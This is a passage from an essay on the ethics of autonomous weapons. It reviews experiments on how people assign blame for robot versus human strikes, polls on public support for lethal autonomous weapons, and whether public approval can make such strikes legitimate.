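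Participants thought the bombing equally wrong whether a robot or a human pilot carried it out. They held the robot less responsible than the pilot, by 0.89 standard deviations, but the robot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. Sparrow had expected people to balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants did not.

The general received *more* blame when he sent the robot than when he sent the human pilot, by 0.65 standard deviations, and the pattern was similar in all three countries. Kneer and Christen say in their abstract that people partly exculpate human agents who work with such systems. That is true only in that the general who sent the robot got less blame than the human pilot did in the other version. The average blame for the general and pilot together was about the same in both versions, so the robot took some of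 the blame that would have gone to a human, and if a robot cannot deserve blame, that share falls on nobody who deserves it.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found that Americans blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths as the machine's autonomy increased. This can be compatible with the other result, because the operator of a more autonomous drone controls less of what it does, whereas the general chose to send the aircraft in either case. Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) in which superiors avoided more punishment by delegating to machines than to people. So a commander can't count on a robot to protect her from blame, but it may do so in some settings, and it may also protect others, such as its operator.

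These experiments compared machines with people, or more autonomous machines with less autonomous ones. None varied how moral the machine appeared, so we still don't know whether an apparently moral machine shifts blame away from commanders. Researchers could test this by adding a third version of the story, in which the general has been told that the robot passed an ethics test. They would also have to ask participants for their reasons. Participants might blame him less because he took care, which would be reasonable, or because they thought the robot should have known better, which would be the scapegoating that Danaher fears.

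### What opinion can settle

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 22 per cent of the 18,795 people polled supported using them in war, though in India 50 per cent did.

This opposition depends heavily on how accurate people believe autonomous weapons are. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes a 2022 experiment in which 999 American adults had to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a strike on an insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. When the researchers gave no information about errors, 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The share roughly doubled when they said both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. When they said the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to do so, it rose to about 60 per cent, judging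 from the reported odds ratios. Telling participants that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not increase support.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks, although overall support for using the weapons was higher in China.

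These results partly support the critics who fear that ethics will serve as an excuse for delegating the killing. The American participants accepted the researchers' error rates, which they had no way to check. A government could win the same support with a false claim about accuracy, and might gain little from promising that someone would answer for mistakes.

Public attitudes do have some legal importance, because the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence of what that conscience requires. Polls can also show whether a government would lose political support by using a weapon. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) studies legitimacy as people's beliefs about whether wartime actions are appropriate. It starts from the puzzle that the public seems to see French drone strikes in Africa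 as more legitimate than American ones, although both countries use the same type of drone against the same threat, with the same outcomes.

That puzzle also shows why public approval can't settle whether delegating the killing is morally legitimate. If two strikes do the same thing for the same reasons, one is not wrong merely because an unpopular country carried it out. Majority approval also doesn't give a drone's users the driver's consent. In the Nigerian scenario, Americans chose which drone should attack a village where none of them lived, and the researchers did not ask the people whom the attack would have endangered.
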